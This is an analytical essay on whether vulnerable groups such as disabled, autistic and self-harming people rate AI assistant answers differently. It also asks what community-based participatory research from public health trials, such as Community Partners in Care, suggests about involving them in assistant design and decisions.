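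The raters' explanations help explain the gaps. Many Americans heard condescension in the praise for being positive, while Indian raters tended to judge the speaker's intention, which they found encouraging. Americans considered the question about the partner rude to anyone, disabled or not. An Indian rater wrote that such remarks can make disabled people wonder whether a partner stays out of pity. Each comment received only three to five ratings, so one unusual rater could change an average considerably, but the explanations suggest that much of the disagreement is real.

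All four American models gave the ableist comments higher average scores than either group did, from 7.61 for Llama to 9.32 for Gemini. The Indian models ranged from 4.01 to 7.04. Averaging people's ratings may explain part of the gap between the American models and the two groups. If half of the people give a comment 9 and the other half give it 3, their mean is 6, while a model that always matches the first half gives it 9. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now.

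The audit can't show whether disabled people differ from general raters, because no non-disabled people took part and a model's score is a poor substitute for their ratings. But it shows that a developer could recruit only disabled raters and still get opposite verdicts depending on the country.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) examines what disabled readers want from a correction. The researchers had 110 disabled people read short stories about a character with a disability like their own, mark ableist wording, explain the problem and suggest a rewrite. They merged these responses into one set of corrections for each story, and GPT-4o produced another set. Just over a hundred other disabled readers then compared the two sets, believing that AI had written both.

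More readers preferred the AI's corrections (43.9%) than the human ones (23.4%), and 32.7% had no preference. Yet when readers judged the corrections sentence by sentence, they agreed with both sets about equally often. They liked the AI's set because it was concise, consistent and easy to read. They found the human set more empathetic and better informed about disability, but also wordy and sometimes contradictory. Some of the wordiness and contradictions probably came from merging several people's views into one set.

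A preference for clear, well-organized text is not unique to disabled people, and this study had no non-disabled comparison group either. Every participant had a university degree and some training in diversity or disability issues, so they may have been unusually practiced at discussing ableism.

Even these similar participants disagreed about what was ableist. In the first part, agreement measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement) ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual or learning disabilities. In the second part, one reader in the Deaf group objected to forcing people to use "one set of 'acceptable' language", and others complained that corrections had removed a character's deafness from the story. About three quarters of the participants in each part had more than one disability. A rater hired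 for being blind may therefore also be autistic or depressed, and it may be impossible to tell which experience influenced a particular choice.

### Do autistic people want less humanlike chatbots?

The clearest claim that a vulnerable group wants a different kind of assistant is about autistic people. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), a study of people who build humanlike AI, cites earlier research in which autistic people preferred robots and chatbots that seemed less humanlike. Other users may be more satisfied with humanlike ones, especially if they want more human contact. If both findings hold for today's assistants, training on general raters' choices could make an assistant more humanlike and therefore worse for autistic people.

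The evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Rizvi's 2025 dissertation, *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, attributes the preference for less humanlike machines to a 2010 article by Ricks and Colton, but in that article the preference concerns autistic children and physical robots. Children who would rather play with a plain machine than one with a face may not mind, as adults, when a chatbot writes "I'm happy to help". *Attitudes of Children with Autism towards Robots* (2018) reports that autistic children preferred a robot to a human partner in several situations, but this provides little evidence about how human a robot should seem. The children also differed from one another, and those with greater social difficulties seemed likely to benefit less from the robot.

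General users don't agree about humanlike chatbots either. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) read the instructions that participants in the PRISM project had written for an ideal AI. Only 15% mentioned humanlike behavior. Of those, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. One person did not want "cold and robotic responses", while another found humanlike AI "very creepy". Some asked that the AI never sound human unless a user requests it. Participants were giving their first thoughts on an open question, so the 85% who didn't mention humanlike behavior may still have a preference.

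The type of task may also matter. *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024) recommends low to moderate humanlikeness for chatbots that help with work. Some participants thought empathy and humor should be left to humans.

Any difference between autistic and other users is therefore probably one of proportion. Suppose that 2% of users are autistic, and that 60% of them prefer a plain style, compared with 35% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 12 autistic people and 343 others would want the plain style. General raters could outvote those 12, but they would also outvote the 343. A developer would then have good reason to offer the plain style to everybody, without needing to find out who is autistic.

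There is less evidence about people at risk of psychosis. Buck and Maheux asked how often and why such people used chatbots, so their study doesn't show which of two answers they would choose. Kim and colleagues' comparison of children with their parents remains the closest to direct evidence about distressed teenagers.

### Telling a group difference from noise

Even a clear gap between two groups' ratings may not reflect different preferences, because people often contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found that one PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ratings of harm can be just as unstable as ratings of a greeting, which few people have firm opinions about.

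In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another wording of it.

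The same ratings lie behind the finding that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. That figure needs more caution than its frequent appearance in the paper suggests. It rests on a different measure of inconsistency, which the researchers calculated for each person and each theme, such as self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings

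A value well below 1 means the person rated requests on the theme more alike than a random selection of requests. The researchers split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five people from each half, and compared their majority verdicts with those of draws from the whole pool. Using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (about 11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% roughly matches the two counts combined (28 of 150), so the effect of filtering alone appears to be closer to 11%.

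The measure could also penalize good judgment. The requests in PluriHarms deliberately range from harmless to dangerous, often on the same subject. Someone who has self-harmed might give a low harm rating to a question about which household objects to keep out of reach and a very high one to a request for a method. Those ratings would count as inconsistent because they differ widely within the theme, while someone who rated both requests 90 would look reliable. The more consistent half of the annotators gave higher harm ratings on average, so the filter favors stricter people, but it is unknown whether they are also better judges.

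Li and colleagues found that personal traits such as age, education, politics and experience of online abuse explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings on their own, while features of the requests explained about 27%. Group differences could still matter, because the traits did not include disability or mental illness, and a small overall effect can conceal large differences on particular items, as it does in the ratings from India and the United States. One of the most divisive requests was for the objects that the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. People who have self-harmed might view that request differently from other raters.

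Asking people the same question twice gives a researcher an estimate of the noise. In a simple model, raters have no preference in a share n of cases and flip a coin each time, and otherwise always give the same answer. They will then agree with themselves in 1 − n/2 of cases, so agreement of 85% implies that n is 30%. If p is the share of a group that favors the plain answer when its members do have a preference, the share that a survey would record is

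(1 − n) × p + n/2

Suppose p is 70% in a vulnerable group and 40% among general raters. With n at 30%, the survey would record 64% and 43%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 21. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would then need about 85 people in each group to detect the gap reliably, instead of about 40. Noise is therefore especially harmful in studies of groups that are hard to recruit.

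Noise can also make two groups appear to differ when they don't. If p is 70% in both groups, but n is 10% in one and 50% in the other, the recorded shares will be 68% and 60%. This could easily happen if one group includes blind people struggling with a badly designed rating page. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Inconsistent answers still need interpretation, because a teenager who likes a warm answer at midnight and dislikes it the next morning may have a real preference that depends on mood.

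Groups also differ in more than the condition under study, a problem that matched controls address. In PluriHarms, people with more education tended to give lower harm ratings. If we compared the graduates in Smith and colleagues' study with an ordinary pool of raters, we might therefore mistake an effect of education for an effect of disability. A better comparison would have disabled and non-disabled people of similar age, education and country rate the same answers under the same instructions. Kim and colleagues came close to this by pairing children with their own parents, which held family background constant.

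Repeats and controls don't show whether two groups understand the question in the same way, but asking raters for their reasons can. A contractor may take "helpful" to mean informative while a distressed teenager takes it to mean comforting, and both may apply their meaning consistently. Raters explained 44% of their choices in the Community Alignment dataset, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews with 10 to 20 raters for the most important datasets. In Smith and colleagues' study, many disabled readers favored an AI because they found its corrections easier to read. Without their reasons, the votes would have suggested that they trusted the AI's judgment of ableism over that of other disabled people.

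## What is community-based participatory research, and does it improve results?

Asking raters for their reasons helps explain their choices, but researchers still decide which answers to show, what to ask and how to use the replies. In community-based participatory research (CBPR), researchers share those decisions with the people the research is about, from choosing the question to using the results. Group members or organizations that help make these decisions are called community partners, while participants only supply data. If a developer hired a hundred blind people as raters and gave them its usual instructions, they would all be participants rather than partners.

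Public health researchers have used community-based participatory research for decades, and some have tested whether it makes people healthier. Their results are the best available guide to what partnership with communities might add to an AI assistant, although there are important differences between health programs and software.

### Where the approach came from

*Examining the links between community participation and health outcomes* (Rifkin, 2014) describes a 1920s experiment in Ding Xian, China, in which local people helped deliver health services in an area that had no doctors trained in Western medicine. In 1978 the member states of the World Health Organization made community participation a principle of primary health care in the Alma-Ata Declaration. Several governments responded by training villagers as community health workers, modelled on China's "barefoot doctors". The governments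 expected this to provide cheap care, encourage healthier habits and lead communities to take charge of their own health.

Rifkin calls these expectations "somewhat idealistic". The workers cost more than governments had hoped, and local people did not reliably support the services. Communities also had little say in designing many of the programs. Advocates then began to demand a role for communities in decisions as well as in delivery, and "empowerment" replaced "participation" as the favored word.

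*Building a Community-Academic Partnership* reports that in 2004 a roundtable of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended community partnership in all phases of research. American Indian nations have been able to insist on such partnership. Many run their own ethics boards, and some require ownership of all data and approve every publication, according to Hearod, Wetherill and colleagues (2019) in *Community-Based Participatory Intervention Research with American Indian Communities*.

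### How a project runs

It is easy to endorse the principles of CBPR but hard to check whether a project follows them. The principles include equal partnership, learning in both directions and a balance between research and action. A list from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which *Feasibility and Preliminary Effectiveness* reproduces, adds community self-determination and long-term commitment. Hearod and colleagues used a more practical tool, a checklist of 25 questions for judging how participatory a project is.

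The checklist roughly follows the course of a project. Researchers and partners first agree on how to manage it and remove barriers that would keep some people out. They develop or refine the research question together. Partners can then help collect and analyze the data and interpret the findings. The two sides also agree on who owns the data and how to settle disputes over what the results mean. The last questions include whether anyone has committed to act on the findings and whether the work can continue afterwards.

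In a British project with Somali parents of autistic children, members of Autism Independence, a network of such parents, helped specify the research questions, conduct the study, draw up recommendations and share the results. *It was like walking without knowing where I was going* reports that the network's founder, who was on the study team, had to mediate between parents' desire for quick improvements and the slower pace of research.

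The best-known example in autism research is the Academic Autism Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education (AASPIRE), which began around 2006. It brings researchers together with autistic people and their families to set priorities and run projects, and it has produced healthcare toolkits for autistic people, according to *Autism research is in crisis*. In 2011 AASPIRE published a model based on its first five years, and in 2019 it published guidelines for including autistic adults as both co-researchers and study participants, according to *Autistic Perspectives on the Future of Clinical Autism Research* (2022). Researchers did not always include autistic people themselves. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* cites an early review of biomarker research in which the studies had involved only parents.

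One current project is fairly similar to an AI developer's work. An AASPIRE team formed in 2022 advises a study that uses machine learning to examine suicide risk and mental health care among autistic people. *Protocol for socioecological study of autism, suicide risk, and mental health care* describes a team that includes non-speaking members and people who have used mental health services. The team is due to meet about four times a year to comment on which variables to analyze, what the early findings mean and how to solve problems.

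This sounds more like advice than shared control. O'Mara-Eves, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *The effectiveness of community engagement in public health interventions for disadvantaged groups*, list five levels of engagement: giving information, consultation, joint decision-making, acting together, and supporting a community's independent interests. The autism study appears to be consultation, even though AASPIRE is known for sharing power. So a partnership's reputation doesn't show how much its members decide in a particular project.

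AASPIRE's toolkits show that partners can produce usable materials. A controlled comparison is needed to find out whether toolkits made this way help patients more than those written by clinicians alone.

### What 131 controlled studies found

O'Mara-Eves and colleagues combined 131 studies that compared health programs involving the community with alternatives such as usual care or no program. The programs covered topics such as smoking, diet, breastfeeding and drug use. Most took place in the United States, and 45% of the studies assigned people or places at random.

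Because the studies measured different things, the researchers converted each result to a common scale, the standardized mean difference, or d:

d = (average of the program group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose a program encourages people to eat vegetables, and the standard deviation is two portions a day. A d of 0.33 would mean that people in the program ate about two thirds of a portion more a day than the comparison group.

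The pooled effect on health behavior was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.40. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the program group did better than 63% of the comparison group. The effect on health itself, measured by weight, cholesterol and similar outcomes, was about half as large (0.16).

Effects vary widely around these averages. From the spread that O'Mara-Eves and colleagues report, one can estimate that 95% of such programs would have true effects between about −0.27 and 0.93, and that roughly one in seven would do no good or some harm.

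It is also unclear how long the benefits last. Twenty studies measured health behavior again later, and their pooled effect was 0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.34. That range includes both a harmful effect and one as large as the original 0.33. The results varied so much that O'Mara-Eves and colleagues consider the average "not particularly meaningful". The lower average also doesn't prove that the benefit faded, because most of the 131 studies didn't check whether their effects lasted.

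Most of the studies can't separate the effect of involving the community from the effect of the program. If residents help plan free exercise classes for their neighborhood, any benefit could come from the classes, the residents' involvement, or both. Only 13 studies gave two groups the same program and involved the community in just one group. Their pooled effect was 0.34, almost identical to the 0.33 in the other studies.

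O'Mara-Eves and colleagues take the match as a sign that mixing the two kinds of study did not bias their result. The match is also rather odd, because if the classes themselves did any good, the studies that tested classes and planning together should have found a larger effect than those that tested planning alone. Engagement may account for nearly all of the benefit, but with only 13 studies, chance or differences in subject could easily have produced the match. The researchers' examples of such studies also compare peers with professionals as teachers of the same material, so they isolate the effect of who delivers a program, while a developer would want to know the effect of who designs it.

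The form of participation may matter a good deal, as the effects on health behavior suggest:

| How the community took part | Studies | Average number of people per study | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered the program | 38 | 310 | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| Collaborated on the design | 16 | 1,925 | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.51 |
| Identified the health need | 17 | 1,067 | 0.31 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
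| Gave views on the design when consulted | 27 | 849 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.38 |
| Other, such as little involvement | 7 | 757 | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.42 |

Delivery by community members had the largest effect, but differences this big would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the form of participation made no difference. This kind of delivery also tends to be more intense, often one-on-one or in small groups, which could explain its larger effect. The studies of it were also smaller, and across the whole collection, less precise studies tended to report larger effects. This pattern can appear when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. O'Mara-Eves and colleagues think their search method partly protected against this, because they found most studies through reviews that had looked for unpublished work.

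Helping to fine-tune an assistant is much more like helping to design a program than delivering it. In the peer-led programs, a mother who had breastfed might visit a new mother at home, and the theory is that people listen to her because she has credibility, expertise or empathy. A woman who has recovered from psychosis and now compares chatbot answers never meets the users, who can't ask her questions or see that she recovered. An assistant could imitate her voice, but it would be claiming an experience it never had, and a user who discovered this might trust it less.

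A developer should therefore look at the 0.32 for collaboration and the 0.25 for consultation rather than the 0.47. Merely hiring members of a vulnerable group to rate answers is at best a form of consultation. Even 0.25 probably overestimates what their involvement would add, because most of the studies behind it compared a whole program with something different or with nothing, whereas an assistant's users would get an assistant either way.

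The studies also provide little evidence about some of the groups that matter here. Most concerned ethnic minorities or people on low incomes. Six dealt with at-risk young people, including pregnant teenagers, and their pooled effect was 0.45, with a wide interval from 0.17 to 0.73. The breakdown by group has no separate category for disabled people or people with mental illness.

### Community Partners in Care

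Community Partners in Care, a trial on depression in two poor areas of Los Angeles, South Los Angeles and Hollywood-Metro, tested design input more directly. Academics and community organizations ran it together under a variant of CBPR that works mainly through local agencies. *Community Interventions to Promote Mental Health and Social Equity* reports that a 2015 review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, identified the trial as the only high-quality study of what community engagement and planning add.

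Pluscedia Williams was one of the community partners. As a girl she regularly took the train from Compton to see a psychiatrist in Los Angeles, and she took prescription medicines for years before learning, as an adult, that she had depression. *Engaging Communities to Improve Depression Treatment* (2018), an article by the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which helped fund the work, quotes her on the time before the study: "I didn't think I was valuable or that my voice counted." She later co-authored the three-year results.

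Partners influenced the trial from the start. At community meetings, residents named the places where depressed people look for help, so the trial included churches, parks, hair salons and exercise clubs as well as clinics. Partners in South Los Angeles asked the trial to include more African Americans and people in substance abuse programs, and those in Hollywood-Metro asked for more homeless people and seniors. Partners also had the researchers ask one item of the depression questionnaire both with and without the word "depression". Answers to the two versions had a correlation of 0.99, so the change made almost no difference.

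The researchers paired similar programs and randomly assigned one of each pair to each approach. Both groups received the same toolkit for treating depression, with manuals for therapists and case managers, guidance on medication and material for patients. In the comparison group, experts offered each program webinars and site visits, though only one primary care site accepted a visit. In the other group, program administrators held meetings every two weeks for four or five months, led jointly by community members and academics. They adapted the toolkit, planned joint training and worked out how to coordinate their services. They also planned resilience classes in which people without professional training would introduce ideas from cognitive behavioral therapy.

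The groups differed in more than who did the planning. The shared-planning group offered more hours of training, and more staff attended. Its administrators also received lists of the clients enrolled in the study, while administrators in the expert-assistance group did not, except at one agency where the two groups shared a waiting room. The trial therefore tested shared planning together with the extra activity it generated. That may be the right test for someone deciding whether to involve a community, but it can't show that residents' ideas were better than the experts'.

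Staff screened 4,440 adults at 93 programs and enrolled 1,246 who scored at least 10 on the questionnaire, a common cutoff for depression. The researchers analyzed 1,018 of them. Nearly nine in ten were Latino or African American, and about three quarters lived below the poverty line. Wells, Jones and colleagues, in *Community-Partnered Cluster-Randomized Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Community Engagement and Planning*, published the six-month results in 2013:

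| Outcome at six months | Expert assistance | Shared planning | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor mental health-related quality of life | 51.4% | 44.1% | Yes |
| Still at or above the depression cutoff | 67.0% | 61.7% | No |
| Mental wellness | 33.6% | 45.9% | Yes |
| Physically active | 40.3% | 49.6% | Yes |
| Homeless or at high risk of it | 39.8% | 29.7% | Yes |
| Working for pay | 23.5% | 24.7% | No |
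| Hospital stay for mental health or substance use | 10.5% | 5.8% | Yes |

The first two outcomes were the trial's primary ones. Community members had asked for the next four subjects: wellness, physical activity, homelessness and employment. Shared planning did clearly better on three of these four. The shared-planning group started with a smaller share of clients at high risk of homelessness (49%, against 56%), but the analysis adjusted for this difference.

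The difference between the groups depended on whether recovery was defined clinically or by the community. By a loose clinical definition, scoring below 10 on the depression questionnaire, about 38% of the shared-planning group and 33% of the other group were no longer depressed, a gap that chance could explain. But the gap in mental wellness, the community's measure, was 12 percentage points. Clients met the standard for wellness if they had felt calm, happy or energetic for at least a good part of the previous four weeks. About 40% already met it at the beginning, when all of them had screened positive for depression. A man who slept badly and blamed himself for everything, yet felt calm on most afternoons, would be classed as depressed on the questionnaire but mentally well on the community's measure.

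Neither measure is wrong, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same program. The gap in wellness arose both because the share rose in the other group and because it fell in the expert-assistance group, from 39% to 34%. The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely one is to look favorable by chance, so a community's list of outcomes needs to be set before anyone sees the results.

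### What happened after six months

The evidence for shared planning was weaker after a year. In *12-Month Outcomes of Community Engagement Versus Technical Assistance*, Chung, Ong and colleagues (2014) found that 44.3% of the shared-planning group had poor mental health-related quality of life at 12 months, compared with 50.8% of the other group. Their planned comparison favored shared planning, but 28% of the clients had not completed the 12-month survey, so the researchers had to estimate the missing answers. They also tried three alternative sets of assumptions about the missing answers or the effect of time, and chance could explain the difference under each one. The six-month result held up under two of the three.

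Average scores differed even less, by 0.6 points on a 100-point scale of mental health-related quality of life at six months (d of roughly 0.08), which is well within the range of chance. Shared planning seems to have kept some people from falling below the cutoff for poor quality of life without raising the average much.

*A Community-Partnered, Participatory, Cluster-Randomized Study of Depression Care Quality Improvement* (Ong, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports results for the 600 clients the researchers reached after three years. The groups did not differ in depression or in mental health-related quality of life. They differed modestly on the two outcomes that the community had prioritized for this stage. The shared-planning group scored 1.2 points higher on physical health-related quality of life and spent fewer nights in hospital for mental health or substance use. Neither difference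 was clear when the researchers compared how much each group had changed since the study began.

The community's priorities had also changed, from wellness, activity, work and housing at six months to physical health and hospital nights at three years. Partners learn from results as researchers do, and *Multi-Sector Assessment and Client-Perception of Social Need at Long-Term Follow-Up* reports that they pressed for later surveys to cover life satisfaction and whether clients felt they had support with housing, money and legal problems. But when the target outcomes change, it is harder to tell whether a benefit lasted.

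PCORI wrote in its article that the coalition approach had "more-positive long-term effects for patients", and mentioned further down that mental health had not differed. A reader who stopped early could easily conclude that shared planning had improved depression over the long term.

The most lasting effect may have been on where people went for help. *Comparative Effectiveness of Two Models of Depression Services Quality Improvement* looks separately at clients recruited through community programs, such as churches and senior centers, and clients recruited in health care. After three years, community clients in the shared-planning group averaged 4.5 visits to a primary care doctor in six months, compared with 2.4 in the other group, and 33% of them took an antidepressant, compared with 14%. Clients recruited in health care used more community services if they were in the shared-planning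 group. The analysis was exploratory and made many comparisons, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. They would fit the idea that the meetings built lasting ties between agencies, so that a pastor, for example, knew which clinic to call.

Because both groups received the toolkit, the trial can't show how either would have compared with no program. Its leaders had already used this kind of partnership in the same communities for years. The trial also left out programs that focused only on psychotic disorders, so it offers little evidence about people with psychosis.

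### Reviews with more doubtful results

Hearod and colleagues examined 42 CBPR studies with American Indian communities, published between 1995 and 2016. They scored each study on the 25-question checklist and looked for a link between the score and health outcomes. They could not conclude that more participation led to better health. This is unsurprising, since about three quarters of the studies were observational, only two were experiments, and half reported greater knowledge as their main outcome.

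The same studies also produced practical changes that would not show up in a health measure. In one project on access to food, grocery stores reallocated shelf space and a farmers' market got machines that accept food-assistance cards. Hearod and colleagues believe that CBPR improves outcomes of this kind for communities. An earlier review they cite, by Viswanathan and colleagues (2004), reached a similar view. It found that CBPR was associated with better research and more research skills in the community, but that there was too little evidence on health or cost savings.

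The CBPR label also covers very different arrangements. Of the 42 studies, 31 had approval from a tribal review board or an equivalent body, but only 15 listed a community partner as a co-author. Authorship is a crude measure of influence, but these figures suggest that communities more often had the power to approve research than a role in writing it up.

Rifkin is more skeptical about searching for a general effect. In her review, which mostly covers other reviews, she found that researchers have no standard definition of "community" or "participation", and that where participation did improve health, the result depended on the place. She argues that participation is a process that can help a specific intervention succeed, such as safer care at birth, and that researchers should study how it does so instead of testing it as if it were a drug.

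The most impressive result in this literature, also covered in her review, comes from seven randomized trials in Malawi, India, Bangladesh and Nepal, in which women met in groups to identify problems around pregnancy and birth and act on them. Where there were groups, the odds of death were 23% lower for newborns and 37% lower for mothers. In the four trials in which at least 30% of pregnant women joined a group, the odds were 33% lower for newborns and 55% lower for mothers. Participation can evidently save lives when many of the people at risk take part.

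A later synthesis is more favorable than Rifkin's, though its evidence is not much stronger. *Community participation in health services development, implementation, and evaluation* (Haldane, Chuah and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 49 studies from richer countries and concluded that community involvement improves health, particularly when the organizations behind it work well. Only 12 of the studies reported health outcomes, and six were randomized trials. Most reported results such as better working relationships or more awareness of a health problem. The review excluded projects that used CBPR "merely to suggest ideas" without involving the community in carrying out the program. Collecting preference data and then training a model in private would probably be excluded for the same reason.

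### What could carry over to an assistant

Community partners change what researchers measure, which is the finding that transfers most easily to AI development. In Los Angeles, a trial that used only the depression questionnaire would have missed the differences in wellness and housing. AI developers also choose what to measure when they decide what counts as a good answer. People who have lived through psychosis might care more about whether users slept that night or called a friend than about whether they liked the conversation. Partners can give this kind of input without meeting the users, and it can apply to any number of them.

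Partners could also help with recruitment because they know where to find people. In the Los Angeles trial, 96% of the people approached agreed to screening and 94% of those eligible enrolled. Without a comparison, nobody can say how much the partnership contributed to these rates. Still, a developer that recruited through organizations people already trusted would probably reach some who would never sign up with a data-labeling company. Written agreements about data ownership and disputes would work much the same way in software. A few partners may not represent everyone who shares their condition, a separate problem that health projects have not solved either.

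The size of the health benefits is much less likely to transfer. In the trials of women's groups, the benefit was greatest where a large share of the women at risk attended. If 200 depressed teenagers help to train an assistant that a million use, only 0.02% of the group has taken part. The other 999,800 may get better answers, but they don't gain the friends, confidence or practice in solving problems that people who attend a group may get from it.

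Local adaptation is another difficulty. The two planning councils in Los Angeles started from the same toolkit, but South Los Angeles trained local people to train others, while Hollywood-Metro used group discussions of cases to decide how the training should change. Each council could fit its plan to one part of the city, but an assistant's default behavior has to work in both places and in thousands of others, including India, where disabled people judged some remarks very differently from disabled Americans.

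It is harder to predict whether the effects would last longer in software. Health programs depend on staff who leave and funding that ends, and Chung and colleagues suggest that the end of active support may explain the weaker results after a year. A fine-tuned model doesn't lose its training when support ends. But developers replace their models often, and a new model will reflect the partners' input only if the developer reuses their data or writes their conclusions into its behavior policy.

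Small benefits are more valuable and easier to detect when many people use a system. Suppose partnership improved scores on a standard measure of mental health-related quality of life by only 0.05 standard deviations (d = 0.05). Among a million distressed users, about half of whom would otherwise score below the cutoff for poor quality of life, that improvement would lift roughly 20,000 above it. A decline of the same size would push about as many below it.

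A trial with two equal groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, or roughly 6,400 per group for a d of 0.05. That is very large for a health trial but small for a popular assistant. A developer could fine-tune two versions of the same model on equal amounts of preference data and randomly assign consenting users to each. Community partners would choose the questions and answers to compare for one version but not the other. To apply the lessons from Los Angeles, the developer would record both clinical symptoms and outcomes the partners had chosen in advance, and keep measuring them for at least a year.

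## Who can speak for a group, and who decides?

A developer that wants community partners to choose which answers to compare has to find people who can speak for the group. It also has to decide what happens when those partners disagree with it. Both problems depend on what the developer asks the partners for.

Suppose a 16-year-old tells an assistant that she has been hurting herself and that nobody knows. The assistant could immediately give her a crisis line number and urge her to tell an adult. Or it could first ask whether she is injured and safe, let her talk, and mention the crisis line later. The developer may also have to decide whether to alert her parents.

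Companies already make such choices. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), in September 2025 ChatGPT directed users who expressed suicidal intent to crisis hotlines, and OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police. A month later, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) described consulting experts on how to notify parents when a teenager may be in distress.

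### Three roles for a rater

A rater who used to self-harm might prefer the answer that lets the girl talk first. The rater's choice would be treated very differently under Coyne's three roles for raters.

If raters extend the developer's judgment, the developer has already decided, for example, that an answer should give the crisis line first, and raters apply that decision to thousands of conversations. A rater who prefers the other answer is then mistaken, and the developer can correct her or drop her from the pool. The developer doesn't owe people who self-harm any particular say in its guidance, so their safety depends on how good that guidance is.

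If raters supply evidence, her disagreement is a reason to think again. Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community believes. Whether an immediate hotline number makes people close the conversation is a question of fact. People who have been in that position may foresee harms that outsiders miss, so the developer should look for varied experience rather than a proportional sample. Whether people who self-harm find the answer insulting is a question about their views, so it calls for a representative sample of them. If they split 60 to 40, the developer should treat the split as the finding, because a majority vote would erase it. In both cases, the developer can overrule the group, for instance if a trial showed that more people got help when the number came first.

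If raters hold authority, the developer must follow their decision even when it thinks they are wrong. Coyne argues that raters have this authority only if the developer consents and the pool of raters is representative. But a representative pool gives authority to the public rather than to people who self-harm. If they made up 5% of a panel of 1,000, the other 950 members could outvote them every time.

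Coyne mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even when their numbers alone would not give them any. A stronger argument for giving a group influence may be that its members bear most of the consequences of a bad answer. That supports giving them a say over the answers they receive, but it is a much weaker reason to give them a say over what the assistant tells a worried friend or a novelist who raises the same subject.

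| Role | What the developer asks | If the rater disagrees with the developer | What people who self-harm are owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer fits our guidance? | She is wrong | Good guidance |
| Evidence | Given what you know, would this answer hurt someone? | The developer reconsiders | A serious hearing |
| Authority | Which answer should the assistant give? | The developer complies | A share in a binding decision |

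Coyne recommends splitting up the judgments instead of choosing one role for all of them. In the girl's case, the developer could set the general tone itself. Clinicians could say when an injury needs treatment, and people who have self-harmed could say which replies would have made them stop talking. Reasonable people will still disagree about whether to alert her parents even when they have all the facts, so that question is the best candidate for a decision by people with authority.

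Developers can also claim to give a group more control than it has. A company might announce that people with experience of self-harm decided how its assistant responds, even though it had removed everyone who disagreed with its own labels. Coyne calls this risk "responsibility laundering", because blame for a harmful answer would seem to pass to people who never had real control over it.

### The ladder of participation

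City planners faced the same problem in the 1960s, when American programs for poor neighborhoods promised residents a part in planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on her experience as a federal adviser on such programs to sort the results into eight rungs by how much power residents had. She called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

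| Rung | In Arnstein's cities | A counterpart for answers about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents govern a program | A users' organization runs its own assistant |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most seats or a veto | A users' panel has the final say on these answers |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under agreed rules | A joint board must approve changes |
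| 5. Placation | A few chosen residents advise, and officials judge the advice | An advisory council without a vote |
| 4. Consultation | Surveys and public hearings | Raters compare answers |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans | The developer publishes its behavior policy |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat complaints as the residents' own problem | A user who objects to a cold answer receives coping tips |
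| 1. Manipulation | Residents endorse plans they had no chance to question | The developer lists "community advisers" who never saw the answers |

In one of Arnstein's examples of consultation, repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible. If they had known that free health insurance was an option, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. A rater who compares two answers to the girl is in a similar position, because the rater can't ask for a third, such as an offer to connect the girl to a human counselor.

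Most current practice sits in the middle of the ladder. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) classed RLHF as consultation in every respect, because the developer sets the goal and raters mostly rank pairs of answers. Projects that ask the public to help write rules invite broader discussion, but they don't guarantee that participants' input will change the model. *The Right to AI* (2025) also places users at informing or consultation "at best". *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that one-off consultations and transparency reports remain tokenistic when they create no enforceable right to influence a decision.

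OpenAI's council on well-being fits the placation rung because it advises the company, while OpenAI states that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI introduced the council's members by their professional expertise in fields such as psychology and pediatrics. Individual members' feedback did shape the tone of the messages that parents receive. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" for erotic conversations, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reports that the company then delayed the feature but continued to explore it. Technical problems also contributed to the delay, so it is unclear how much the council's vote mattered.

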